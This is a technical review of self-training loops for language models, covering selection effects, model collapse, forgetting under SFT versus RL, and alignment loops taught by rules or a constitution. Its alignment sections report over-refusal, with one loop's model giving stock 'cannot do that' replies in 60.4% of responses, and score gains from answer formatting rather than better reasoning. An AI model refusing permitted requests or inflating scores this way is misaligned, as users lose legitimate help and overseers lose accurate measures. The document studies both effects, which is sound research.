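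Keeping only the top-ranked response can narrow a model's style faster than keeping every response that meets a pass mark. If half the model's responses are plain and half are warm, and the judge always ranks warm ones higher, developers who keep the best of four will keep a plain response only when all four are plain. The share of plain responses then falls from 50% to 6% in one round and almost to zero in the next. *RAFT* also kept the highest-scoring response, though a real reward model would seldom rank one style higher every time.

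*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same kind of concentration in an image generator. With each round of training on images selected to match a preference, the generator produced more aeroplanes, the most preferred class in the data.

### Learning across prompts

The derivation treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one can raise the pass rate on another. Suppose a model passes half the time on questions about rashes and once in a thousand tries on questions about coughs. With 30 samples, the chance of getting at least one acceptable response to a cough question is 3%. If training on rashes raises the pass rate on coughs to 5%, that chance becomes 79%, and the second round will probably have examples that the first lacked. *STaR* relied on this kind of progress to continue beyond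 one round. A second round can also help if the first did not fully fit the accepted responses.

In their experiments, Song and colleagues didn't observe that mastering simple tasks improved performance on harder ones, though they call it conceivable. Accuracy sometimes rose by more than selection could explain, and they traced the excess to formatting. After fine-tuning, the model put its answer where the scoring program expected it, which raised the score without improving the reasoning.

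### Sharpening

Selection can be useful even when it adds no information, because a model can have knowledge that it can't readily use. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but in the worst case, no known method can efficiently find its most likely response among all possible ones. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that moves a model towards responses it already rates highly. On this view, the loop does the search once, during training, so that the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question.

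Their simplest rating is the log probability of the whole response. To check that it tracks quality, they drew up to 50 responses per question from each of several models, on tasks that included mathematics, logic and science, and picked the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but didn't always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Where the model was weak, probability predicted correctness poorly, and the method sometimes favoured short answers that left out useful reasoning.

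They also prove that fine-tuning on a model's top-rated samples requires a number of samples that grows with 1/p, where p is the original probability of the best response. If the best response is 100 tokens long and the model gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.8, seeing that exact response once takes about five billion draws on average. Many other wordings may be just as good, so this example overstates the difficulty in practice, but the principle also applies to any type of response that the model almost never gives. RL with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses can avoid the dependence on 1/p in some idealised theoretical settings.

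*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many rounds and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It shows that a single update can fail when the initial model spreads its probability thinly across responses, but that the effect of a poor initial model shrinks exponentially over rounds. The proof assumes that the model's top response always keeps some minimum probability and stays clearly more probable than any other.

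However, the guarantee concerns only the model's confidence, because the reward is again its own log probability. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results. In the earlier example, the model began its answer with "think", "can't" or "suspect" at probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If these were three complete responses, one round would change their probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. After two rounds, "think" would have a probability of 0.99 and "can't" less than 0.01. The model would become more consistent, as the theorem guarantees, but would almost never give the response that follows the rule. Sharpening worked in mathematics because, as Huang and colleagues found, correct answers tended to be more probable than wrong ones. A developer who wants to change a model's most common behaviour can't rely on this, and needs a judge that scores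 responses against the rule.

### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues measure a judge's contribution with the generation–verification gap, which, for tasks with right and wrong answers, is the accuracy of the accepted responses minus the accuracy of all responses. For example, half of a model's answers might be correct, and the judge might accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers would then be correct, so the gap would be about 17 percentage points. If the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and training on the accepted answers gains nothing.

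The experiments measured the gap in base models that judged 128 of their own answers to each question. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 had an accuracy of 53.2% and a gap of 4.1 points when it reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model had no gap under that method. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model with 72 billion parameters, since a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question can't recognise the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, most models had no gap, but Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. How much repeated self-training can add therefore depends heavily on the task.

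In the full loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With a different judging method, based on the probability of the word "Correct", the gap vanished after one round. This resembles what happens when a judge always makes the same mistakes, because one round removes the wrong answers it can detect and leaves those it accepts.

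To see whether the model was losing correct answers, the researchers measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, it rose for small k but fell for large k, which suggests that the model was settling on wrong answers to some questions and losing rare correct ones. Replacing the self-judge with a larger but imperfect model didn't prevent the fall, but judging by the known correct answers did. So at least in this experiment, the loss came from the judge's mistakes rather than from self-training itself.

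These models date from 2023 and 2024. For some forms of judging, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew with pretraining compute, so newer models may well judge their own answers better. The speed at which the gap closed did not depend on size in this way.

### Diversity and competence over five rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tested the sceptics' claim more directly. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The first round was SFT on the answers supplied with each dataset. In later rounds, they ran the loop with rejection sampling, judging answers against the known solutions. They also ran versions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

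Accuracy rose at first, then generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. In the SFT version, LLaMA2-7B gained 12.3 points on GSM8K and reached 53.9%, while gains on programming were at most 2.4 points.

Wu and colleagues then examined Mistral-7B in more detail. They took the problems that the first-round model had missed but a later model solved, and let the first-round model try each up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the loop taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce, but taught it hardly any new skills.

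The inference is weaker for the common-sense questions, because 64 guesses at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right option. Even where the inference holds, it matters less for behavioural rules than for mathematics. Most models can already decline to diagnose a rash, but developers want them to do so every time. Users usually see one response, so raising the rate from one response in 64 to nearly all of them is a large practical change, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

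The narrowing is a more serious problem for alignment. Wu and colleagues measured diversity by repeated phrases, similarity of meaning and the variety of equations. All three measures showed diversity falling over the rounds in every version, among both correct and incorrect answers. The selection derivation doesn't predict this loss of diversity for a perfect judge.

The sampling settings are one possible explanation. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which favours tokens that are already likely by raising each token's probability to the power 1/0.75 before rescaling. If the model fits those samples exactly, the effect compounds with each round of self-training. After four rounds, a 60 to 40 split between "doctor" and "dermatologist" becomes 78 to 22, even if the judge favours neither word. But Song and colleagues used a similar temperature and saw no fall in pass@k when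 they judged responses against known answers, so a model can apparently lose variety without losing the ability to find a correct answer.

Losing variety is harmless if only synonyms disappear, but experiments by Hou and colleagues suggest that a model that loses rare methods could lack the one a new problem needs. Wu and colleagues took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on harder algebra problems from another dataset. Accuracy fell significantly over the rounds of SFT. With DPO it rose, but mainly on the easier problems, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The researchers suggest that falling diversity may be the cause, but they didn't test this. Every version in the experiment used a self-training loop, so the results can't show whether training for as long on fixed answers would have done less damage.

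### Model collapse

Earlier warnings about self-training came from experiments without a judge. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. Rare kinds of output disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety or resemblance to the original data.

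Chance alone can narrow the model. A response with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, a model that fitted those samples exactly would never produce it again. If this process is repeated for long enough, only one response remains. The chance that a given response is the one left equals its original probability, so it need not be one that anyone preferred.

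Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of that text, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Over successive generations, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline in performance was minor. The later models also wrote some sequences that the original model would almost never have produced. A competent judge would reject much of that text, but the judge could not restore rare responses that had stopped appearing.

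Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the damage comes from discarding the old data. They pretrained small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's text replaced the previous data, the loss on real stories rose, and it rose faster at a lower sampling temperature. When they added the new text to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. With equally large sets of purely synthetic text, the loss still rose, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

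Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. Each round adds new error. If new data replace old, every round contributes equally, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 times the first round's error. If the synthetic dataset is replaced each time by a larger one, round i contributes 1/i as much as the first, and the total is about 5.2 times the first round's error. If data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the whole, so their squared error is weighted by 1/i². The total is then about 1.6 times the first round's error, and it never exceeds 1.65 times, however many rounds are run.

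Later work mostly supports this reply but limits it. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that the error stays bounded when developers add to the original data instead of discarding it. A bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves found that image generators trained on accumulating data kept getting slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses.

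### Reference examples in a judged loop

An alignment loop has no exact equivalent of real data, but developers can keep a fixed set of reference responses in the training mix. In the earlier example, if 10% of each round's training data comes from a reference set split evenly between warm and plain responses, the warm style reaches 73% after ten rounds instead of 86%. It eventually settles at 77% instead of replacing the plain style entirely. With 20% reference data, it settles at 66%.

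This calculation assumes that the judge's preferences stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which people choose the outputs and gradually come to prefer what they see. If the model trains only on chosen outputs, one option eventually takes over, and an early advantage can decide which one. If the training data also include a large enough share of reference data, the system settles into the same stable mixture wherever it starts.

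A model that judges its own responses may create a similar feedback loop, since each update changes both how it writes and how it judges. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, argue that such a judge can drift and reinforce the model's biases unless real data continually correct it. They instead train one model both to write examples and to tell them from real ones, so every round includes real examples.

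Reference responses from people or another model would bring back some of the forgetting the loop was supposed to avoid. The model's own accepted responses from the first round would cause less forgetting, because they still contain nearly the original mix of styles. They would slow the narrowing, but they wouldn't add anything the model couldn't already write.

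## Fresh responses each round compared with one fixed batch

A developer who reuses a model's first-round responses has to generate them only once, while the loop samples new ones every round. The extra sampling is worthwhile only if some of the benefit comes from using new responses. If the benefit comes only from the model having written its own training data, the first batch should work just as well in every round.

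Three versions of SFT can separate these explanations. One trains on outside responses, another on a fixed batch of the model's own responses, and a third on responses that developers regenerate from the model as it changes. Comparing the first two shows the effect of who wrote the responses, and comparing the last two shows the effect of when they were written.

### Outside, frozen and renewed responses

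In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues ran all three versions alongside RL. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on one target task at a time. The tasks were MMLU, Countdown and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. "Gain" measures learning as the rise in accuracy on held-out questions from the target task, in percentage points. "Drop" measures forgetting as the average fall across five other tests: the remaining two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

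The outside responses were correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. For the frozen batch, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt from the initial model and kept every correct one. For the renewed version, they sampled a new batch from the current model at the start of each epoch (pass through the data). Both versions trained for two epochs. RL sampled new responses at every step.

These are the results for the larger models after training on IFEval:

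| | Llama 3.1 8B, gain | Llama 3.1 8B, drop | Qwen 2.5 7B, gain | Qwen 2.5 7B, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside responses | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| RL (REINFORCE) | 17.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| RL (GRPO) | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

The models learned the most and forgot the most with SFT. With REINFORCE, the form of RL closest to the loop, Llama forgot about a quarter as much as with SFT on outside responses. Qwen's small drop with REINFORCE is less impressive because the model also learned little.

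On the other two tasks, SFT had no such advantage in learning. With SFT, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost 36.4 elsewhere, whereas with GRPO it gained 60.4 and lost nothing. In a test that compares a model's chat responses with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate also fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL.

Authorship alone didn't reliably prevent forgetting. The table gives the drops for the two smaller models.

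| Model and target task | Outside responses | Frozen own responses | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The frozen batch caused less forgetting than outside responses in three of six cases and more in the other three. It caused more forgetting than RL in all six.

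Chen and colleagues tested fresh responses each round only on the two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as targets. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on outside responses, with little or no forgetting. It also ran for more rounds, because the researchers continued training until it reached that accuracy. Longer training would normally be expected to cause more forgetting, so the extra rounds don't explain why there was so little.

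The extra rounds supplied more distinct responses. With five samples per prompt in each round, ten rounds would produce 50 per prompt, compared with five in the frozen batch. The researchers could have drawn all 50 from the initial model and used each accepted one once. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the benefit comes from sampling an updated model or from not repeating responses. The earlier derivation suggests that avoiding repetition may matter more, since in the ideal case the nearest rule-following distribution stays the same from round to round.

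Lowering the learning rate didn't make training on a fixed batch equivalent to training on fresh responses each round. The researchers reduced the rate to a tenth of its usual value and also tried ten epochs. The model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task.

Another of their experiments shows that SFT on a fixed dataset can come close to RL. They saved the responses a model generated during a GRPO run, then used them for SFT. The SFT model gained slightly less than the RL model and forgot slightly more. The responses stayed fixed during SFT, but they came from successive versions of an improving model. Shenfeld et al. and Hou et al. also got close to RL by training on answers from an RL-trained model. The dataset may therefore need responses from later, better versions of the model, but they may not have to be fresh when training starts.

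### Frozen batches that reduced forgetting

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, report better results from a fixed batch. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answer each training question once and kept the answer if a judge considered it equivalent to the reference. Otherwise, they showed the model the reference and asked for a paraphrase. They used the reference only if the paraphrase also failed. In the final dataset for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, 50% of the answers were the model's own, 42% were paraphrases and 8% were reference answers.

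The model's own text can be much closer to its original distribution than reference text is. In one programming exercise, the model gave its own correct solution a log probability of −36.6 and the reference solution −84.3, even though the two programs did the same thing. Training on its own solution therefore started with a loss about 48 nats lower.

The table compares SFT on reference answers with SFT on the mostly self-written dataset. The last two columns give the average fall, in points, on four older benchmarks.

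| Task | Accuracy before | After reference answers | After mostly own text | Fall after reference answers | Fall after mostly own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 40.3% | 53.4% | 56.9% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Programming | 22.2% | 32.8% | 39.4% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 64.7% | 60.0% | 67.1% | 5.8 | 2.5 |

The model learned more and forgot about half as much. Another version, which paraphrased the reference answers without first trying the model's own, lowered scores by 3.4, 1.5 and 2.8 points. Text closer to what the model would have written seems to have caused less forgetting. But even the best dataset caused some, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether generating fresh responses each round would have prevented it.

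A fixed batch of a model's own responses can also reinforce its existing behaviour. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) first had each model generate 10,000 short dialogues, including both the questions and the answers. They mixed these, without judging them, with 10,000 outside examples of tasks such as translation and summarising, then trained each model on the mixture for three epochs.

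When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on the tasks alone, its GSM8K score fell from 75.8% to 65.6%. It fell only to 70.1% when they added an existing collection of dialogues, and to 74.2% when they added the model's own dialogues. About 5% of the model's own dialogues concerned mathematics, logic or programming. The score was still 73.7% after the researchers removed these, so the protection didn't come mainly from training on mathematics.

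To test directly whether authorship matters, Sun and colleagues replaced Llama's dialogues with ones from other models. Dialogues from Llama 3 70B gave a GSM8K score of 72.8%, those from Qwen2.5 7B gave 62.4%, and those from Llama 2 7B gave 50.3%. The last two scores were lower than the score with no added dialogues. All these batches were frozen, so timing can't explain the results. But the topics may have differed, because each model wrote its own questions. Llama's own dialogues also weren't the best on every test, as those from Llama 3 70B better preserved its ability to follow instructions.

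The claim that this method maintained general ability in all 50 comparisons is too strong. Full fine-tuning on the tasks alone reduced Llama 2 7B's IFEval score from 44.6% to 0.7%. Adding the model's own dialogues raised the score to 25.1%, a large improvement but far from full recovery.

A fixed batch of the original model's responses is better suited to preserving old behaviour, because the original model is the right standard for that behaviour and its responses don't go out of date. If developers instead sampled fresh responses from a model that had already forgotten something, they could reinforce the forgetting. The original model is a poorer source of responses for a new task, because it may fail on many prompts that a later version can answer.

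### Renewal between tasks and at every step

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied an intermediate schedule that renewed the model's own examples between tasks but repeated them for several epochs within each task. They trained models on eight tasks in sequence. After each task, the current model answered prompts from all the tasks so far, and a program scored the answers. The researchers added the best answers to the next task's data, with 50 for every 5,000 new examples. For the final task, this meant only about seven examples from each earlier task.

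Forgetting here means the average change in a task's score between the end of training on it and the end of the sequence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the change was −13.9 points with no reminders, −4.3 with the original reference answers as reminders, and −2.3 with the model's own answers. With ten times as many reminders, reference answers gave −1.4 and the model's own answers −0.7. But the model's lowest-scoring answers gave −3.5, worse than the reference answers, so the advantage of using its own answers depended on their quality.

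This experiment doesn't isolate renewal either, because it has no version that saves the model's answers after each task and never updates them. The published numbers also need checking. In a variant that scores answers by the model's own confidence, Qwen3-8B exceeds Qwen2.5-7B by exactly 2.58 points on all eight tasks, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance in separate training runs. For Qwen2.5, the eight scores with reference answers average 65.5, but the paper gives their overall accuracy as 62.6. Using the average of the individual scores would reduce the advantage of training on the model's own answers from 2.9 points to 0.6. These results therefore only weakly support renewal.

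*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SFT with two kinds of self-distillation. In both, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees the reference answer instead of a set of rules. In the fresh version, the student writes a new response at each step and the teacher scores it. In the fixed version, the teacher and student both score the reference answer, so the model doesn't need to generate anything.

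The table shows accuracy on the new task, then average performance on five older benchmarks, both in per cent. The news questions are about events after the models' training data ended.

| New task and method | Qwen2.5-3B, new | Qwen2.5-3B, older | Llama 3.1 8B, new | Llama 3.1 8B, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, before training | 34.0 | 64.4 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 60.8 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
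| Fresh self-distillation | 55.7 | 61.7 | 35.1 | 66.0 |
| Fixed self-distillation | 66.3 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| News, before training | 1.5 | 64.4 | 0.3 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 36.8 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| Fresh self-distillation | 10.3 | 59.7 | 5.8 | 65.1 |
| Fixed self-distillation | 38.0 | 57.9 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

Fresh responses preserved more of the models' earlier performance, but the models learned less. With news, for example, a student that hasn't learned who won an election will probably give the wrong name, and the teacher then has to score the rest of an answer that is already wrong. The models may have retained more partly because they learned so little.

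The fresh version also made Llama worse at tool use than it was before training. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and got nearly the same result each time. An unlucky run therefore does not explain the result, but a poor configuration might, because their published learning-rate search covered only the news task. Fresh responses also did not always preserve older abilities. After Qwen3-8B-Base learned tool use, its IFEval score fell from 40.8% to 17.1% with fresh self-distillation and to 33.1% with SFT.

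Responses can also come from a slightly older version of the model without slowing learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with one and four updates per batch of responses, using two models on four science subjects and tool use. After five hours of training, four updates gave higher accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons. On chemistry questions, for example, Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% with four updates and 63.4% with one.

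Both versions had equal time rather than equal numbers of updates, which favours reusing each batch. GRPO also adjusts for changes in a response's probability since it was sampled, whereas ordinary SFT doesn't. The result therefore can't show how long an SFT loop could reuse its responses. It also concerns accuracy on the trained tasks rather than forgetting.

### Reconciling the results

Researchers disagree partly because they compare the frozen batch with different things. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training Llama 3.2 1B on IFEval with a frozen batch of its own responses reduced the drop from 26.2 points to 6.9. This is a larger proportional improvement than Gupta and colleagues found, and it looks disappointing only because RL reduced the drop to 1.6.

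The choice of older benchmarks affects the results too. All four in Gupta and colleagues' experiment use multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to a model's written responses. The task-only training that almost eliminated Llama 2 7B's ability to follow instructions lowered its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU only from 47.2% to 46.7%. Chen and colleagues included tests in which the model has to write out a solution, so the drops they report aren't directly comparable with those in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

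Learning rates also differed. Sun and colleagues used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used 0.000005 for the larger models and 0.0001 for the two small ones, which supplied the six comparisons between outside and frozen responses. The high rate may have made the frozen batches look worse, but it can't be the only cause of forgetting, because Llama 3.1 8B lost 27.8 points after training on outside IFEval responses at the lower rate.

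The number of epochs matters because the effects of accidental wording choices add up when a batch is repeated, but tend to cancel out across fresh samples. With small updates, ten passes over one batch produce about ten times the accidental shift of one pass, while ten independent batches typically produce a shift only √10, or about 3.2, times as large. This simplified calculation suggests that sampling fresh responses should matter more in long training runs. For two passes, the figures are 2 and 1.4, so the calculation doesn't easily explain the severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues found after two epochs.

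How far a task is from the model's existing behaviour partly explains when fresh responses can help. Mistral's first answer was acceptable for 66% of the reading questions, 50% of the mathematics problems and 30% of the programming exercises. Keeping only acceptable answers would have left no examples for the rest, but Gupta and colleagues filled most of those gaps with paraphrases. Fresh responses can also fill them if training on the successes makes the model succeed on new prompts, but they can't supply a news fact that the model never generates. Distance doesn't explain every result, though. Llama 3.2 1B's largest drop from using a fixed batch was on MMLU, where every correct response was one it had already produced.

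The evidence supports training a model on its own text rather than a very different writer's when both are good enough to teach the task. The evidence for generating fresh responses each round is promising but more limited. The only direct comparison used two related models, and it changed both the number of distinct responses and when they were generated, so it can't separate the two effects.

### The cost of sampling

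The IFEval experiment shows roughly how much sampling is needed. It had 13,000 training prompts, and both the frozen-batch and RL versions sampled five responses to each. The table's figures are calculated assuming five responses per prompt on every schedule and batches of 128 prompts.

| When the model writes responses | Responses over two epochs | Responses over ten epochs | Changes of sampling model over ten epochs |
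|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 65,000 | 65,000 | 0 |
| At the start of each epoch | 130,000 | 650,000 | 9 |
| At each step | 130,000 | 650,000 | About 1,000 |

Sampling once takes the least compute. Sampling every epoch requires as many responses as sampling every step but is easier to organise. Developers can generate 65,000 responses in bulk, then train on them without interruption. When sampling at every step, they have to either pause training until each new set of responses is ready or continue with slightly older ones while another machine generates more.

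Self-distillation also requires the teacher to score each response. Hübotter and colleagues found that this added relatively little time, because a model can score all the tokens in an existing response at once but has to generate them one after another. On programming problems, their method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. A more informative training signal may therefore save more time than sampling less often.

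Judging responses can take more work than generating them. A program can check IFEval responses with very little compute, but checking a rule such as "do not give a diagnosis, and say why" requires a person or a capable model to read each response. At one minute per response, a person would need about 1,080 hours to judge a single batch of 65,000 and about 10,800 hours to judge ten fresh batches.

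## Whether self-training improves rule-following in new situations

A test of whether self-training teaches a rule should include new kinds of case, such as the child's cough, and requests that the rule allows, such as the question about eczema. Refusing allowed requests is called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would pass any test that didn't measure over-refusal, and few experiments on self-training measure it properly.

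### Early alignment loops

Guo and colleagues started their loop, ISARA, with 64 question-and-answer pairs about one kind of harm, such as discrimination. In each round, the model wrote 512 new questions and answered them while eight examples were in its prompt. A program removed duplicates, fragments and answers that merely repeated the question, but no judge checked whether the answers were safe. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers and the original pairs, leaving the examples out of the prompt. This amounts to context distillation with examples in place of rules.

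Averaged over three kinds of harm, LLaMA-7B gave harmful responses to 27.1% of the test questions before training, 11.3% after SFT on the 64 pairs alone, and 5.6% after two rounds of the loop. These questions concerned the same kind of harm as the training data. When the researchers trained the model on one kind of harm and tested it on others, its responses became less harmful there too. This is evidence of transfer to new subjects, though all the questions came from one collection, BeaverTails, which was also used to train the classifier that judged the responses. A separate model rated the responses no less helpful than before, but that rating doesn't show whether LLaMA-7B still answered harmless questions that sound harmful.

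*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) describes a self-training loop without a judge. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-7B 16 written principles and a few examples to follow when answering prompts, then fine-tuned it on its answers with the principles and examples removed from the prompts. They split 7,500 prompts across three, five or seven rounds. Open-ended answers improved over the first three to five rounds and then got worse.

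This loop also produced a clear case of over-refusal. With five fixed examples, two of them refusals, 60.4% of the third-round model's responses resembled a stock statement that an AI language model cannot do something. The figure fell to 23.4% when the researchers drew the examples from a varied pool of 48, only five of which were refusals. Either the greater variety or the smaller share of refusals could explain the improvement. In both versions, refusals were more common in the model's responses than in the examples.

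In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the rule was to recognise questions that have no definite answer and explain why. One example is the question of which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, where there is a fruit. Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B rewrote answerable questions into unanswerable ones, then answered them using prompts that stated what was wrong with each question. Each model also scored its own question-answer pairs by how much they differed from the originals.

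On one set of new questions with the same four kinds of flaw, Vicuna's F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 0.55 to 0.68 and LLaMA-2's from 0.43 to 0.63. False alarms lower F1, as misses do, so the score partly accounts for over-refusal. The gains shrank over three rounds. When GPT-4 judged the responses, those from the third round won an average of 56% of comparisons with first-round responses and 53% with second-round ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the data stopped improving because every round started from the same answerable questions.

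Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also let the model judge itself. In their loop, I-SHEEP, Qwen-1.5 base models of six sizes wrote 10,000 instructions and responses per round and scored them for quality and for following the instruction. The researchers discarded low-scoring pairs and restarted training from the base model each round. On IFEval, the 72-billion-parameter model followed every instruction in 35.7% of prompts after one round and 44.6% after five, then fell to 42.3% in the sixth. The 32-billion-parameter model peaked in the third round. Smaller models peaked in the second, at most two points above the first, and two points is about one standard error on IFEval's 541 prompts.

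The improvement didn't extend reliably to conversations with more than one turn. The largest model's score on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up, rose to 7.97 out of 10 in the third training round but dropped to 5.45 in the fourth, mainly because its second answers got worse. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on single exchanges, but this can't be the whole explanation because the earlier rounds did the same.

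### Several rounds with the same amount of data

The experiments on forgetting did not settle whether repeated rounds help when the total number of examples stays the same. The early alignment loops provide some evidence, though for learning rather than forgetting. In the table, "one round" means the original model wrote, in a single batch, as many examples as the loop produced over all its rounds. ISARA's totals include examples that were later filtered out, and I-SHEEP trained its final model only on the last round's examples. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and HHH tests whether it prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

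| Loop, model and measure | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ISARA, LLaMA-7B, harmful responses | 12.8% | 5.6% after two |
| ISARA, OPT-6.7B, harmful responses | 12.0% | 9.2% after two |
| Step-On-Feet, LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 40.8% | 43.1% after three, 45.5% after five, 44.8% after seven |
| Step-On-Feet, LLaMA-2-7B, HHH | 70.5% | 70.1% after three, 67.1% after five, 67.9% after seven |
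| I-SHEEP, Qwen-1.5 72B, IFEval | 38.1% | 41.2% after three |

Repeated rounds usually did better than one, which is some evidence that an improved model writes better training data. The large fall in harmful responses from LLaMA-7B is hard to attribute to chance, but the differences for OPT-6.7B and on IFEval are each less than two standard errors. The HHH score fell with repeated rounds. Sorting the prompts from easy to hard raised the five-round HHH score to 71.5%, but the test has just over 200 questions, so that is only about two more correct answers than after one round.

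These loops mostly started from models that had only been pretrained. Such a model still has to learn to answer as an assistant, so its scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with a particular rule. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from this, but newer models may be better judges. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model, write its own prompts and choose the better of two responses to each. Its length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 51.1% to 69.2%, and training on its own choices gave better results than training on those of a separate reward model. However, the researchers used preference optimisation instead of SFT, and measured general chat quality rather than obedience to a rule.

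A program can check rules such as "use at least 200 words" more reliably. Chen and colleagues used one in their loop on IFEval, but the test questions came from the same task as the training questions. A stricter test would be to train the model on some types of instruction, such as word counts and formats, and test it on a type that was not in its training, such as avoiding a particular letter.

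### A constitution taught through safety prompts

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) reports a more demanding test of transfer. Max Kirkby and Charles O'Neill trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts about violence, incitement and violations of privacy, using a shortened version of Claude's constitution that ranked safety first, then helpfulness and honesty. They gave the constitution only to a judge or a copy of the model, never to the model being trained.

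The test used BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense. In one, the user says that developers accept 64% of an AI tool's code suggestions and that this share grows by 8 percentage points per quarter, then asks how to reorganise code review once it reaches 100% and nobody changes anything. A model that has learned to be honest should object to the premise. The researchers kept 50 questions unchanged and rewrote the other 50 to make sense. In the rewritten version of this example, the user asks when the acceptance rate is likely to level off. A model that objected to everything would do well on the original questions but badly on the rewritten ones.

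They compared five methods.

| Method | Training responses | Better than the original model at rejecting nonsense? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on self-refined responses | Written, judged and revised by Qwen, then frozen | No |
| SFT on responses refined with outside feedback | Written and revised by Qwen with feedback from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then frozen | No |
| Self-distillation on the copy's responses | Written by a frozen copy of Qwen that saw the constitution | No |
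| RL (GRPO) | Fresh responses from the current model, each scored as a whole by Sonnet | No |
| On-policy self-distillation | Fresh responses from the current model, with every token scored by the frozen copy | Yes |

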